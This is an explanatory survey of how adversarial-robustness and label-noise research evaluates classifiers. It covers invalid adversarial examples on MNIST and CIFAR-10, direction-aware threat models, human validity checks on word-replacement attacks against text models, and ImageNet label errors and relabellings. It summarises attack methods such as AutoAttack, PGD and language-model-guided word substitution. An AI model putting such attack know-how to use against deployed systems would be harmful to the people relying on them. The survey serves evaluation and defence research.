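A classifier can err by changing its answer when the correct answer stays the same, or by keeping its answer when the correct answer changes. Tramèr and colleagues argue that training a classifier to ignore all changes up to a fixed size cannot prevent both errors. In one of their examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the picture by an ℓ2 distance of 19, while random noise of the same ℓ2 size is imperceptible. A classifier should change its answer for the pineapple but not for the noise, and ℓ2 distance does not distinguish the two.

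The general argument has four steps:

1. For each picture x, let ε\*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives it a different class. For the goldfinch, this is at most 19.
2. The distance does not match human judgement, so some pictures lie farther than ε\*(x) from x and still show the original class. A goldfinch with slightly stronger noise is one.
3. Suppose developers train the classifier to keep its answer for all changes up to some ε that is no larger than ε\*(x). They have asked nothing of it for the noisier goldfinch, so it may get that picture wrong. It can still be too sensitive.
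4. Suppose they choose an ε larger than ε\*(x). If training succeeds, the classifier must give the pineapple the label "goldfinch". It is now too insensitive.

In the third step the classifier *may* err, and in the fourth it *must*, so the argument does not rule out a classifier that is right about every picture. Such a classifier would call the noisy bird a goldfinch and the pineapple a pineapple. The argument does rule out reaching that classifier by requiring constant answers within a large enough ball around each picture. As in the problem on a line, a perfect classifier would lose points on a benchmark with ε above ε\*(x). Because ε\*(x) differs from picture to picture, a single budget can be too large for some pictures and too small for others.

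Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if, for any picture, every picture of the same class is closer than every picture of any other class. Such a distance might keep perturbations from changing the correct answer, but they prove that building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

Given an aligned distance and one correctly labelled picture from each class, we can classify any new picture correctly by returning the class of the nearest labelled picture. By the definition of alignment, that picture must have the same class as the new one. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, we can define an aligned distance that is 0 between two pictures if the classifier puts them in the same class and 1 if it does not.

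The lemma is correct, but alignment is a stronger condition than a robustness test needs. Alignment requires that a close-up of a panda's face be nearer to a distant panda in the snow than to any picture of a bear. A robustness test needs only a set of changes to each picture that preserve its class, and that set can be conservative. A budget of zero is trivially safe, and a very small ℓ∞ budget probably is too for most photographs. The practical question is whether the budgets in use are small enough, which people can check by looking at the perturbed pictures.

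### Changing digits within the budget

Tramèr and colleagues checked this on MNIST because it was the only dataset on which networks had become robust to large perturbations. Their attack does not use a network. It takes a test digit, say an 8, and slightly rotates, shifts, shears and resizes each training digit from the other classes to find the version closest to the 8, which might be a 3. It then changes the 8's pixels towards those of that 3 as far as the perturbation limit allows.

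They ran this with the ℓ∞ distance and with ℓ0, the number of pixels that change. For ℓ0, the attack also sorts the changed pixels into clusters and drops those not needed to form the new digit. One of the researchers also altered 50 random digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the ℓ∞ budget.

Forty people each classified 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people who saw the digit agreed on a label other than the original.

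| Attack | Budget | Digits to which people gave a new label |
|---|---|---|
| Automated, ℓ0 | about 26 of 784 pixels, on average | 55% |
| Automated, ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand, ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 26% |
| Automated, ℓ∞ | 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand, ℓ∞ | 0.4 | 88% |

None of the 100 unaltered digits got a new label, and everybody agreed on 98 of them. The gap between 37% and 88% at the same budget means that the automated attack misses most of the possible class changes. A budget of 0.4 is very large for MNIST. Strokes have pixel values close to 1 and the background is close to 0, so an attacker can fade an old stroke to 0.6 and raise a new one to 0.4, leaving little contrast between them.

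Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network on the altered digits. The network was certified (proven) robust on 87% of MNIST's test digits at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4. On the 100 automated examples at that budget, it gave the original label 96% of the time. Its label matched people's on about 60% of them (63% in the detailed results). On the 50 handmade examples, its label matched people's 12% of the time, about the same as random guessing among ten digits.

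The proof is correct. It guarantees that the network's answer stays constant, and it did, even though the digits changed. People changed their label on 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the handmade ones, so a network that never changed its answer would agree with them almost exactly as often as this one did. A classifier that always agreed with people would change its answer on 88% of the 50 handmade digits, so its robust accuracy on them would be about 12% under the usual scoring. That is far below the certified network's 87%, even though the certified network agrees with people less often on these digits.

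The certified network is an extreme case because it provably keeps the old label. An ordinary network and one trained against PGD at a budget of 0.3 show a similar pattern. Under a PGD attack of that size, the ordinary network's robust accuracy is 0% and the PGD-trained network's is 92%. On the altered digits that people assigned to a new class at that budget, the ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time and the PGD-trained network never did. This set of digits is small because only about a fifth of the automated attacks at 0.3 succeeded.

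Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks with budgets from 0 to 0.4. The larger the training budget, the less often the network agreed with people about altered digits. A network trained at 0.2 agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did on digits altered by 0.3 or more, although its training included no changes that large. Its robust accuracy under PGD at 0.3 was only 6%, so the unwanted insensitivity extended beyond the training budget with almost no gain in robustness there. This result is stronger evidence of a trade-off than the certified network's, because it does not follow from logic alone.

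A network can learn to ignore changes that turn one digit into another and still do well on the MNIST test set. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to MNIST being too tidy. Its digits are centred and straightened, and the in-between shapes that an attacker produces hardly occur in it. The classes are also easy to separate by properties that have little to do with their meaning. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8, and a change of 0.4 per pixel doesn't affect it.

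In one artificial problem, the true class is the sign of a first feature, which is always +½ or −½. A second feature is +1 or −1, and in the collected data it nearly always has the same sign as the first. A classifier that reads only the second feature is almost always right, and no change smaller than 1 can alter its answer. But a change slightly larger than ½ to the first feature can flip the true class. Against changes of up to 0.99, the classifier is almost perfectly robust by the usual measure, yet an attacker can make it wrong about every input.

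If developers know a feature is irrelevant, they can vary it at random during training so the network stops relying on it. On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to adversarial training. The networks then agreed with people more often, but those trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than a network with no defence.

All of these budgets are far above those used for photographs, such as the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, or about 0.03. For photographs, Tramèr and colleagues rely on earlier experiments. In one, ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 pictures, and in another, changes of 32/255 could blend one class into another. Those changes are three to four times the standard budget, so it remains unclear whether changes within that budget can also alter the correct answer.

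### Invalid examples on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the network that tops RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking, with a robust accuracy of 73.71%. They also trained more than 200 other networks, varying the network size and the amount of data, and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off at a robust accuracy of about 90%, even with unlimited training data of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. They then tested the standard perturbation budget directly to find out why the limit was below 100%.

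Under AutoAttack, the top network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three people assigned the attacked version of each of these to one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high, working at their own pace over several days. OpenAI's GPT-4 did the same task. The three people then classified the clean versions.

On average, the three people matched the original label on about 64% of the attacked pictures that the network misclassified, and GPT-4 matched it on 44%. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would have been right about the other 7,371 pictures, which the network classified correctly under attack. Under that assumption, average human accuracy across all the pictures is 90.46%.

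Bartoldson and colleagues called a picture valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. They used this rule because people sometimes guess, so counting every picture that people got wrong as invalid would reject some valid pictures and accept some invalid ones. Under the rule, 1,902 of the failures were valid and 727 were invalid. They called 39% of the invalid pictures deceptive, meaning that most people made the same mistake as the network. In one of these, the attack turned a horse into something people saw as a dog. The other invalid pictures were ambiguous and showed nothing clearly.

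Without the 727 invalid pictures, the test set has 9,273 pictures, and the network is right on 7,371 of them.

| | All 10,000 pictures | Without the 727 invalid ones |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person, if right wherever the network is right | 90.46% | 96.46% |

By this estimate, more than a quarter of the top network's recorded failures are on images that should not be scored against their original labels. But the estimate has several weaknesses.

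All three judges belonged to the research team and knew what the study was about, so they were not independent. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge the small number of judges and have put some of the pictures in a public quiz so that others can add answers.

Some of the human errors also have nothing to do with the attack. The judges' accuracy was 25% lower on attacked pictures than on clean ones. They therefore disagreed with the label on between 11% and 15% of the clean versions, depending on whether the 25% is relative or in percentage points. This means that three or four of the 9.5 points by which human accuracy falls short of 100% would be missing without any attack. The network's clean accuracy of 93.68% implies that it had also misclassified 632 of the 2,629 pictures before they were attacked. Some of the 727 "invalid" pictures may have been blurry or mislabelled to begin with.

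The opposite error is also possible, because nobody checked the 7,371 attacked pictures on which the network kept the original label. If some of those had changed class, the network was wrong about them but was scored as correct, as with the altered digits. The 90.46% figure is therefore an upper bound on what people would have scored. Bartoldson and colleagues think their curves are supported because both numbers are close to 90%, but given these uncertainties the match could be partly luck.

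The most important problem is that an invalid picture doesn't show whether a valid change could fool the network. Suppose AutoAttack turns a horse into a dog and the network answers "dog". That answer is correct, but the budget allows a vast number of other changes to the same picture, and one of them might leave a clear horse that the network still gets wrong. AutoAttack stops at the first change that makes the network's answer differ from the original label, so it doesn't look for a valid one. Bartoldson and colleagues dropped the 727 pictures without attacking them again.

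So 79.49% is not the network's robust accuracy against valid attacks. If all 727 pictures also have a valid adversarial example within the budget, robust accuracy on the full test set is still 73.71%. If none of them do, it is at most 80.98%, which is (7,371 + 727) / 10,000. A tester could narrow this range by gradually shrinking each invalid perturbation. The network classifies the clean horse correctly but labels the fully perturbed picture "dog", so its label must change somewhere in between. If it changes while people still see a horse, the picture at that point is a valid adversarial example within the budget.

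The 727 invalid pictures are also specific to this network, because AutoAttack designs its changes for the network under test. Other networks on the leaderboard have different invalid pictures, so subtracting the same 727 from their scores would be a mistake.

Attacks on more robust networks probably produce more invalid pictures, meaning pictures whose correct answer has changed. In the earlier studies that Bartoldson and colleagues review, attacks on ordinary networks fooled people only when they saw the picture very briefly. Attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily, even with unlimited viewing time and at small ℓ2 distances on ImageNet. A likely reason is that a robust network relies on features that people use too, so an attacker has to change those features to fool the network. If so, invalid pictures matter most at the top of the leaderboard, where differences of one or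 two points decide the order. They are also a security concern, because an attacker can use a robust network to make pictures that mislead people.

The same thing can happen during training. Bartoldson and colleagues applied the weaker attack from their adversarial training to the picture of the horse, and the result looked like something between a horse and a dog. Adversarial training trains the network to label such a picture "horse". They report this only as a preliminary observation, so it is unknown how often it happens.

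### Measuring the direction of a change

A threat model could take the direction of a change into account if size alone cannot separate safe changes from unsafe ones. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) propose such a model, called Projected Displacement, in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*. In their example, a picture of a rose hip is changed in four separate ways, each with an ℓ∞ size of 240/255. The picture still shows a rose hip after noise, motion blur or stronger colours are applied, but the fourth change turns it into something else.

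They call a direction u unsafe for a picture x if moving far enough along it changes the true class. Let g(x, u) be the distance that one can travel from x along u before the class changes. The threat of a change δ is

d(x, δ) = max over unsafe u of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g(x, u)

Here ⟨δ, u⟩ is the length of δ along u, so the ratio is the fraction of the distance to a new class that δ covers in that direction. The outer maximum is the largest such fraction over all unsafe directions.

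Suppose a picture has only one unsafe direction, and its class changes after a distance of 10 in that direction. A change of length 8 in that direction has a threat of 0.8. A change of length 12 at an angle of 60 degrees to it covers a distance of 6 in that direction, so its threat is 0.6. A change of length 30 at a right angle to it or in the opposite direction has no threat.

With this measure, any change that alters the class has a threat of at least 1, because it points in an unsafe direction and goes at least as far as g(x, u). A perfect classifier therefore keeps its answer for every change with a threat below 1. A budget just below 1 lets in no invalid examples, so the trade-off between the two kinds of error disappears.

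Computing g(x, u) exactly requires knowing the true class of every possible picture, which again amounts to having a perfect classifier, so Muthukumar and colleagues approximate it from training data. For ImageNet, they choose 50 pictures from each of the other 999 classes and count the direction from x towards each of these as unsafe. The class must change somewhere between x and the other picture, and they assume, as a rule of thumb, that it changes halfway. Using the full distance instead would allow changes that turn x almost entirely into the other picture.

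The approximation was tested on changes that should be safe and changes that should not. The safe changes were 30 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, each at five strengths. Each unsafe change was the difference between two validation images from different classes, so adding it to one image produces the other. Any ℓ∞ budget that excluded the unsafe changes also excluded many of the corruptions. Projected Displacement could separate most of the safe changes from the unsafe ones. DreamSim, a neural network distance learned from human similarity judgements, did about as well, but attackers can fool such distances just as they can fool classifiers.

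However, completely replacing one picture with another is an easy case. The test included nothing like the invalid CIFAR-10 pictures, which came from subtle changes within 8/255. An attacker could also find a class-changing direction that doesn't resemble any of the chosen training pictures, and the approximation would then underestimate that direction's threat.

Muthukumar and colleagues also measured six defended ImageNet networks at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, four times RobustBench's, with and without the extra restriction. With the restriction, the best network's robust accuracy rose from 25% to 32%. The network that ranked last without it rose from 4% to 17% and overtook another. They ran AutoAttack as usual and then pulled each result back until it met the restriction. This can undo a successful attack, so the rises don't measure the share of invalid examples. An attack designed for the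 new threat model might find failures that this procedure missed.

Another option is to drop the distance limit, allow large, visible changes, and ask people whether they still see the original class. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, laid coloured geometric patterns over ImageNet pictures. Six people classified pictures from ten easily distinguished classes, 25 at each of four opacity levels, without a time limit. Their average accuracy stayed above 93% even with the strongest pattern, while the accuracy of several networks fell sharply starting with the weakest. These examples are therefore mostly valid, even though the changes far exceed any standard ℓ∞ budget. However, the sample was small, and people would find the task harder with all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

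### Attacks on text

An attacker can change an image's pixels invisibly, but has to replace, misspell or add words to change a text, and readers can see this. Attackers usually limit how many words they alter and try to choose replacements with a similar meaning. But a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so unintended changes to the correct answer are a larger problem for text than for images.

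Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people to judge short reviews of films and services as positive or negative. Some reviews were original, and the others had been altered by one of nine published word-replacement attacks and had fooled a classifier. Readers gave the dataset's label to 88.78% of the original reviews and 71.86% of the attacked ones. The researchers say that people would put 28% of the attacked reviews into a different class. But readers also disagreed with the label on 11% of the originals, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of the disagreement.

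The attacks differ a great deal, as the share of reviews to which readers gave the dataset's label shows:

| How the attack finds replacements | Attack and share with the original label |
|---|---|
| A language model suggests words that fit the gap | BAE 55.4%, CLARE 55.4%, BERTAttack 71.1% |
| An evolutionary search combines replacements | PSO 63.5%, FGA 84.2%, IGA 87.5% |
| A greedy search picks replacements | PWWS 74.8%, TextFooler 85.9%, Kuleshov 86.8% |

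Random guessing between two classes would give 50%, so readers could hardly recover the original label after BAE or CLARE. A likely reason is that a language model selects words that fit the context, and "dull" fits into "the film was ..." as well as "great" does. Dyrmishi and colleagues found no significant difference between the original reviews and those altered by FGA, IGA, Kuleshov or TextFooler.

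They also found no relation between the number of altered words and whether readers still gave the original label. A smaller budget would therefore have made these attacks less noticeable but not more valid. Readers suspected a computer of having altered 60% of the attacked reviews, compared with 21% of the originals, and their suspicion grew with the number of changes. But a reader can find a sentence odd and still have no doubt that the review is negative. The study covers only English reviews of up to 50 words and attacks that replace words.

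Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) report a larger figure in *Adversarial GLUE*, where around 90% of the examples generated by a range of attacks either changed the original meaning or misled human annotators. They applied the attacks to five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests, to build a benchmark called AdvGLUE. The tasks include judging sentiment and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

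The details of their filtering don't quite support this. Software first removed 60% to 80% of the examples. It dropped those that failed to fool all of the models used for the attack, and those in which the attack had altered more than 15% of the words. Neither is evidence that the meaning changed. Five annotators then judged each remaining example. Of these examples, 30% to 40% failed because fewer than four annotators agreed on an answer, and 20% to 30% failed because the annotators agreed on a different label. So annotators rejected roughly 50% to 70% of the examples they saw, but only those given a different label had clearly changed class.

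Even that range may not apply to attacks in general. If an attack actually turns a positive review into a negative one, every competent model will call it negative and will seem to have been fooled when scored against the original label. A filter that keeps only the examples that fool several models may therefore collect invalid ones.

For sentiment, the attacks fooled the models on 63% of the sentences that the models had classified correctly, but on only 6.5% when counting just the examples that passed all of the filters. TextBugger, the most successful attack after filtering, mostly introduces typos such as "fo01ish" for "foolish", which readers can still understand.

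Invalid examples do not fully account for the models' weakness, though. On the finished benchmark, which also includes examples written by people, the language model ELECTRA had an average score of 41.69, compared with 93.16 on the original tasks. The best model that Wang, Xu and colleagues tested reached 60.86. Because the benchmark's examples were deliberately selected to be hard, these scores do not measure how often an attack succeeds on a random sentence. They do confirm that many attacks fool models without changing the answer that people give.

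Some newer evaluations build this kind of check into the scoring. *EST-PRM* (2026) tests process reward models, which grade the steps of a written solution to a mathematics problem. Its attacks rewrite a solution in ways that should not affect whether it is correct, such as padding it with extra steps. Three annotators with research training in mathematics or language processing read 500 of the rewritten solutions without knowing which attack had produced them or what grades the models had given. Their agreement was high (0.82, where 1 is perfect). They found that 99.2% of the padded solutions kept the same final answer, but only 96.4% kept valid reasoning. *EST-PRM* excluded invalid solutions before computing any results, which left 4,687 of 5,000.

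## Wrong and ambiguous labels in test sets

An attack can change an image of a horse into an image of a dog, which makes a correct label wrong. Many labels in test sets are wrong without any attack, and many others are right but leave out other objects in the image. How much this distorts a classifier's score depends on how many labels are wrong and which ones.

### Models of label noise

A noise model gives the probability of each recorded label y, given the picture x and its true label c(x). Let K be the number of classes.

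| Noise model | How the recorded label arises |
|---|---|
| Uniform random | Every picture has the same chance η of a wrong label, and all K − 1 wrong classes are equally likely |
| Class-conditional | The chances depend on the true class: T_ij = P(y = i, given c(x) = j) |
| Instance-dependent | The chances also depend on the picture: P(y = i, given c(x) = j and x) |
| Bounded (Massart) | There are two classes, and each picture has its own chance η(x) of a flipped label, which never exceeds a fixed limit below ½ |
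| Adversarially chosen | An adversary who sees the whole dataset changes any labels they like, up to a share η of them |

The transition matrix T has one column for each true class, and each column adds up to 1. If 8% of leopards are labelled "jaguar" and the rest are labelled correctly, the leopard column contains 0.92, 0.08 and zeros. Uniform noise is the special case with 1 − η on the diagonal and η/(K − 1) everywhere else. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, consider class-conditional noise a reasonable assumption for many datasets, since a leopard is more likely to be labelled "jaguar" than "bathtub". But unlike instance-dependent noise, class-conditional noise assigns the same error probabilities to a sharp close-up and a distant blur of the same animal.

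Under bounded noise, the true label is always the more likely one, so a majority vote among enough independent annotators would recover it. This condition fails for the ImageNet sidewinder that non-experts take for a viper. If most people make the same mistake, extra votes make the wrong answer look more certain. Volkov and colleagues cite evidence that, for classes this similar, one expert's label is better than the average of ten crowd workers' labels.

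Adversarially chosen label noise is easy to confuse with adversarial examples, but it corrupts the label rather than the input. Relabeling an unaltered photograph of a panda as "gibbon" is label noise, whereas an attack that changes the photograph's pixels and leaves the correct label in place produces an adversarial example.

Label errors in real datasets are far from uniform. In their 2024 survey of ImageNet's flaws, Kisel and colleagues had an expert relabel four classes from the weasel family. The recorded label was right for 68% of the validation pictures labelled "mink", 44% of those labelled "weasel", 32% of those labelled "polecat" and 2% (one of 50) of those labelled "black-footed ferret". Most of the pictures labelled "black-footed ferret" show domestic ferrets. ImageNet has no class for domestic ferrets, so a K × K transition matrix has no column for them.

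### What noisy labels do to a score

Let a be the classifier's true accuracy, the share of pictures with h(x) = c(x). Under uniform noise, a prediction can match the recorded label in two ways:

1. The prediction and the label are both right. Uniform noise takes no account of the classifier, so this has probability a(1 − η).
2. The prediction and the label are both wrong, and they name the same class. The prediction is wrong with probability 1 − a, the label is wrong with probability η, and it lands on the predicted class with probability 1/(K − 1).

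Adding the two gives

observed accuracy = a(1 − η) + (1 − a)η/(K − 1)

For a = 0.95, η = 0.03 and K = 10, the first term is 0.9215 and the second is about 0.0002, so a classifier that is right 95% of the time scores about 92.2%. A perfect classifier would score 97%.

The formula is linear in a, so a tester who knows η can solve it for the true accuracy. Its slope is 1 − ηK/(K − 1), or about 0.967 here, so uniform noise slightly narrows the gap between two classifiers. On a large test set, it doesn't change which one is ahead. If wrong labels reverse the ranking on such a set, the noise must be non-uniform.

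Measured robust accuracy has a similar limit. Let r be the share of pictures for which the classifier returns the true label under every allowed perturbation. With uniform noise, the pictures in this group whose recorded label is still correct make up r(1 − η) of the test set. Any other picture counts as correct only if the classifier returns the same wrong class under every allowed perturbation and the recorded label is that class, which adds at most (1 − r)η/(K − 1). With r = 0.70 and the same noise as before, measured robust accuracy is between 67.9% and 68.0%. With r = 1, it is 1 − η, or 97%.

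Under 1% of the CIFAR-10 test labels seem to be wrong, so this ceiling is above 99% and hardly matters to a leaderboard whose top entry scores 73.71%. It matters more for ImageNet. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) checked a sample of ImageNet pictures used in a perturbation test against an earlier relabelling. Of the 473 pictures with at least one accepted label, 49 had an original label that was not among the accepted ones.

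All of this assumes that the classifier's errors are independent of the label errors. Without that assumption, a true accuracy of 95% and a noise rate of 3% are compatible with quite different scores:

| On the 3% of pictures with wrong labels, the classifier | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|
| returns the true class every time | 92% |
| makes an error every time, but not the one in the label | 95% |
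| returns the same wrong class as the label every time | 98% |

An adversary who could rewrite 3% of the labels could produce any score between 92% and 98%. Training can have a similar effect by accident. If the training labels contain the same systematic mistakes as the test labels, a classifier can learn those mistakes and score higher by repeating them.

### Wrong, incomplete, ambiguous or impossible

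So far, every picture has had one true class. On ImageNet, it is necessary to distinguish four problems with a label:

- The label is wrong. The picture labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge.
- The label is right but incomplete. Kisel and colleagues show a picture labelled "computer mouse" that contains objects from at least 11 other classes, including a printer, a desk and an iPod. A classifier that answers "printer" is right and loses a point.
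- The picture is ambiguous. The expert could not identify 30% of the validation pictures labelled "mink", mostly because the animal was too far away or its distinguishing features were hidden. Sometimes the classes themselves are at fault, since ImageNet has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook" computers, and for "sunglass" and "sunglasses".
- No class is valid. Some pictures in the weasel family show voles or tayras, which are not on the list.

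When each picture may have only one label, identical pictures can end up with different labels. Kisel and colleagues found 29 pairs of pixel-for-pixel identical pictures with different labels in the ImageNet validation set. A classifier gives both copies the same answer, so it can match at most one of the labels. Another 797 validation pictures have an identical copy in the training set under a different label. Removing all of these duplicates raised the accuracy of EfficientNetV2, a network trained on ImageNet, from 85.56% to 86.57%.

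Collecting many independent answers helps separate ambiguity from error. CIFAR-10H contains about 50 human votes for each CIFAR-10 test picture. Guo counts a CIFAR-10 label as wrong if the most common vote is for another class, which is the case for 0.8% of the pictures. If 48 of 50 people say "dog" about a picture labelled "cat", the label is almost certainly wrong. If 26 say "dog" and 24 say "cat", the label still counts as wrong, but another 50 people might easily have reversed the result. Reducing the votes to a single label hides the difference between these two cases.

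Disagreement is much more common when people answer freely. VQA v2 is a collection of questions about pictures, each with ten human answers, and the most common answer is the official one. Guo found that for 41,201 of the 214,354 validation questions (19%), fewer than half of the annotators had given the official answer. Many of the other answers are probably acceptable too, so the 19% is a measure of disagreement rather than an error rate.

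### Confident learning

Checking every label by hand is expensive, so auditors often let a network pick out the suspicious ones. Confident learning is a method for doing this that assumes class-conditional noise. It needs only the recorded labels and a network's predicted probabilities for each class, and works as follows:

1. Obtain the probabilities from a network that has not trained on the pictures in question. Otherwise it may simply have memorised their labels.
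2. For each class j, compute a threshold t_j, the average probability that the network gives to class j on pictures labelled j.
3. For each picture, list the classes whose probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, take the most probable. Count the picture in a table, in the row of its recorded label and the column of this likely true class. Pictures that reach no threshold stay out of the table.
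4. Rescale each row so that it adds up to the number of pictures with that label, then divide everything by the total. The result estimates how often each combination of recorded and true label occurs.
5. Add up the entries off the diagonal to get the estimated share of wrong labels, ρ. Rank all n pictures by the probability of the recorded label minus the highest probability of any other class, and flag the ρn pictures at the bottom.

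The thresholds correct for a network that is more confident about some classes than others. Suppose the threshold is 0.90 for cats and 0.60 for dogs. A picture labelled "cat" with a probability of 0.65 for "dog" counts as a likely dog, but a picture labelled "dog" with a probability of 0.70 for "cat" doesn't count as a likely cat, because the network usually gives cats a much higher probability than that.

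Suppose there are 100 pictures with each label. Of those labelled "cat", 72 count as cats, 8 count as dogs, and 20 reach no threshold. Rescaling the 72 and 8 to total 100 gives 90 and 10. Of those labelled "dog", 57 count as dogs and 3 as cats, which become 95 and 5. The estimated share of wrong labels is 15 out of 200, or 7.5%, and the method flags the 15 pictures with the lowest margins.

A confident network can still be wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, Northcutt and colleagues show correctly labelled pictures that the method flagged as possibly mislabelled, including a close-up of part of a sewing machine and a view from an aeroplane's cockpit. The probabilities alone cannot distinguish an unusual picture from a mislabelled one, so a person has to check the flagged pictures.

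Confident learning also misses many errors. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a simpler rule on half of ImageNet's validation set. The rule flags a label if two strong networks both prefer another class. It flagged 994 pictures that confident learning had not, and 66.5% of these had a real label problem, according to human checks. Confident learning flagged only 82 pictures that the rule had not, and 53.7% of these had a real label problem.

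### Ten test sets

Confident learning was the algorithm behind Northcutt and colleagues' audit of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which also covered seven other widely used test sets. For two very large ones, the crowd workers checked only a sample of the flagged examples, and the researchers extrapolated. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flagged labels as errors, which gives an average error rate of at least 3.3% across the ten. The rates for the other seven were:

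| Dataset | Contents | Estimated label errors |
|---|---|---|
| QuickDraw | Doodles by players of an online game | 10.12% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small pictures in 100 classes | 5.85% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews, labelled by star rating | 3.90% |
| IMDB | Film reviews, labelled by the reviewer's score | 2.90% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs in 256 classes | 1.54% |
| AudioSet | Ten-second sound clips | 1.35% |
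| 20 Newsgroups | Messages from online discussion groups | 1.09% |

"Error" here covers more than wrong labels. Of the 725 errors the workers confirmed in IMDB, 552 had no majority for any option. The workers agreed on the opposite label for only 173 reviews, or 0.7% of the test set. The 2,916 ImageNet errors consist of 1,428 pictures with an agreed replacement label, 597 that show both the original class and the proposed one (so their labels are incomplete rather than wrong), 293 that show neither, and 598 without a majority.

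Estimates of how many ImageNet labels are wrong differ mostly because some count pictures that are only missing a second label. Experts reviewed 1,934 ImageNet pictures, spending 67 seconds on each, compared with 5 for crowd workers. They found problems in 41.4% of the flagged pictures and 16.0% of the unflagged ones, from which Northcutt and colleagues conclude that nearly 20% of ImageNet's validation labels are wrong. But over half of the problems in the unflagged pictures were missing second labels. Counting only pictures that don't show the original class reduces the estimate to about 9%.

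Correcting the labels changed the rankings less than the paper's title suggests. The overall order of 34 ImageNet networks stayed largely the same. Large changes appear only on the 1,428 pictures with an agreed replacement label. On these, the large network NASNet falls from first place under the original labels to 29th under the corrected ones, and the small ResNet-18 rises from last to first. ResNet-18 predicts the wrong original label for 6.5% of these pictures and NASNet for 19.6%. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks learn the systematic mistakes in the labels more thoroughly.

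That explanation is plausible, but the way Northcutt and colleagues built the subset makes it hard to be sure. They included a picture only if one network predicted a different label from the given one, and that prediction was the only replacement workers could choose. Networks that make similar predictions therefore have an advantage. On CIFAR-10, VGG-11 overtakes the larger VGG-19, but the subset has only 18 pictures, of which VGG-11 gets 12 right and VGG-19 gets 7. The finding that ResNet-18 overtakes ResNet-50 once 9% of labels are wrong also depends on such a subset, because they simulated the higher noise by removing correctly labelled pictures.

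### ReaL

Two groups have relabelled ImageNet's whole validation set. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) introduced "Reassessed Labels", or ReaL. ImageNet's original workers saw no alternatives to the label they were checking, so they could accept "passenger car" for a school bus. ReaL's raters instead saw up to eight candidate labels side by side.

The candidate labels for each picture were the original label and the suggestions of six networks. On 256 pictures labelled by experts, these candidates covered 97.1% of the valid classes. Beyer and colleagues kept the original label without human review if all six networks agreed with it, as they did for about half of the 50,000 pictures. For each of the remaining 24,889, five raters answered yes, no or maybe to every candidate. A statistical model combined their answers, giving less weight to less reliable raters.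 For animals, it treated the original label as a sixth rater, because that label indirectly reflects the expertise of specialist websites.

Beyer and colleagues relabeled the ImageNet validation set, producing 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures. They dropped the other 3,163 pictures, which got no label. Under the new labels, called ReaL, a prediction counts as correct if it matches any of the picture's accepted labels. The original ImageNet labels score 90.02% on this measure, and two networks scored slightly higher, at 90.55% and 90.54%.

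Beyer and colleagues also looked for signs that networks had learned the labellers' habits. They compared the networks with a hypothetical "unbiased oracle" that picks at random from all the valid labels of a picture. For pictures labelled "desktop computer", which usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, the oracle would match the original label 29.9% of the time, while the best network matched it 71.1% of the time. They conclude that much of the progress on ImageNet came from exploiting biases in the labels.

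This test is weaker than it looks because those pictures came from web searches for "desktop computer". The computer may well be the main subject in them, and a network that always predicts the main subject would also beat a random choice.

### ReImageNet

Volkov and colleagues relabelled ImageNet images from scratch to create ReImageNet. Seven trained annotators worked through groups of related classes. Before labelling each group, they studied its pictures and defined every class, renaming those whose names did not fit. For example, "ear" officially means a spike of grain, but nearly all of its pictures show corn. The annotators then drew a box around every object from the class list that stands out at first glance. Software suggested boxes and classes, which they could accept or ignore.

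The annotators first tried to label every visible object. They gave this up because some objects were only a few dozen pixels across, and the labels came to depend on how hard each annotator looked. Volkov and colleagues revised the rules repeatedly as new problems appeared, and a second round of checking is still under way.

| Classes in the picture | Original label present | Original label absent |
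|---|---|---|
| One | 28,685 | 2,763 |
| Several | 15,279 | 1,387 |
| None | – | 1,886 |

The right-hand column adds up to 6,036 labels, so the figure of about 12% wrong labels includes the 3.8% of pictures with no valid class. The original label is valid for most of the pictures with several classes.

Volkov and colleagues then scored ten models on the 48,114 pictures that have at least one valid class:

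| Kind of model | Original labels | ReImageNet | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat models that accept pictures (3) | 69.5–72.5% | 74.9–77.6% | +5.1 to +6.1 |
| Models that match pictures with captions (3) | 84.9–86.7% | 87.9–89.0% | +2.3 to +3.0 |
| Models that use ImageNet's training labels (4) | 86.5–91.3% | 87.7–91.4% | +0.05 to +1.2 |

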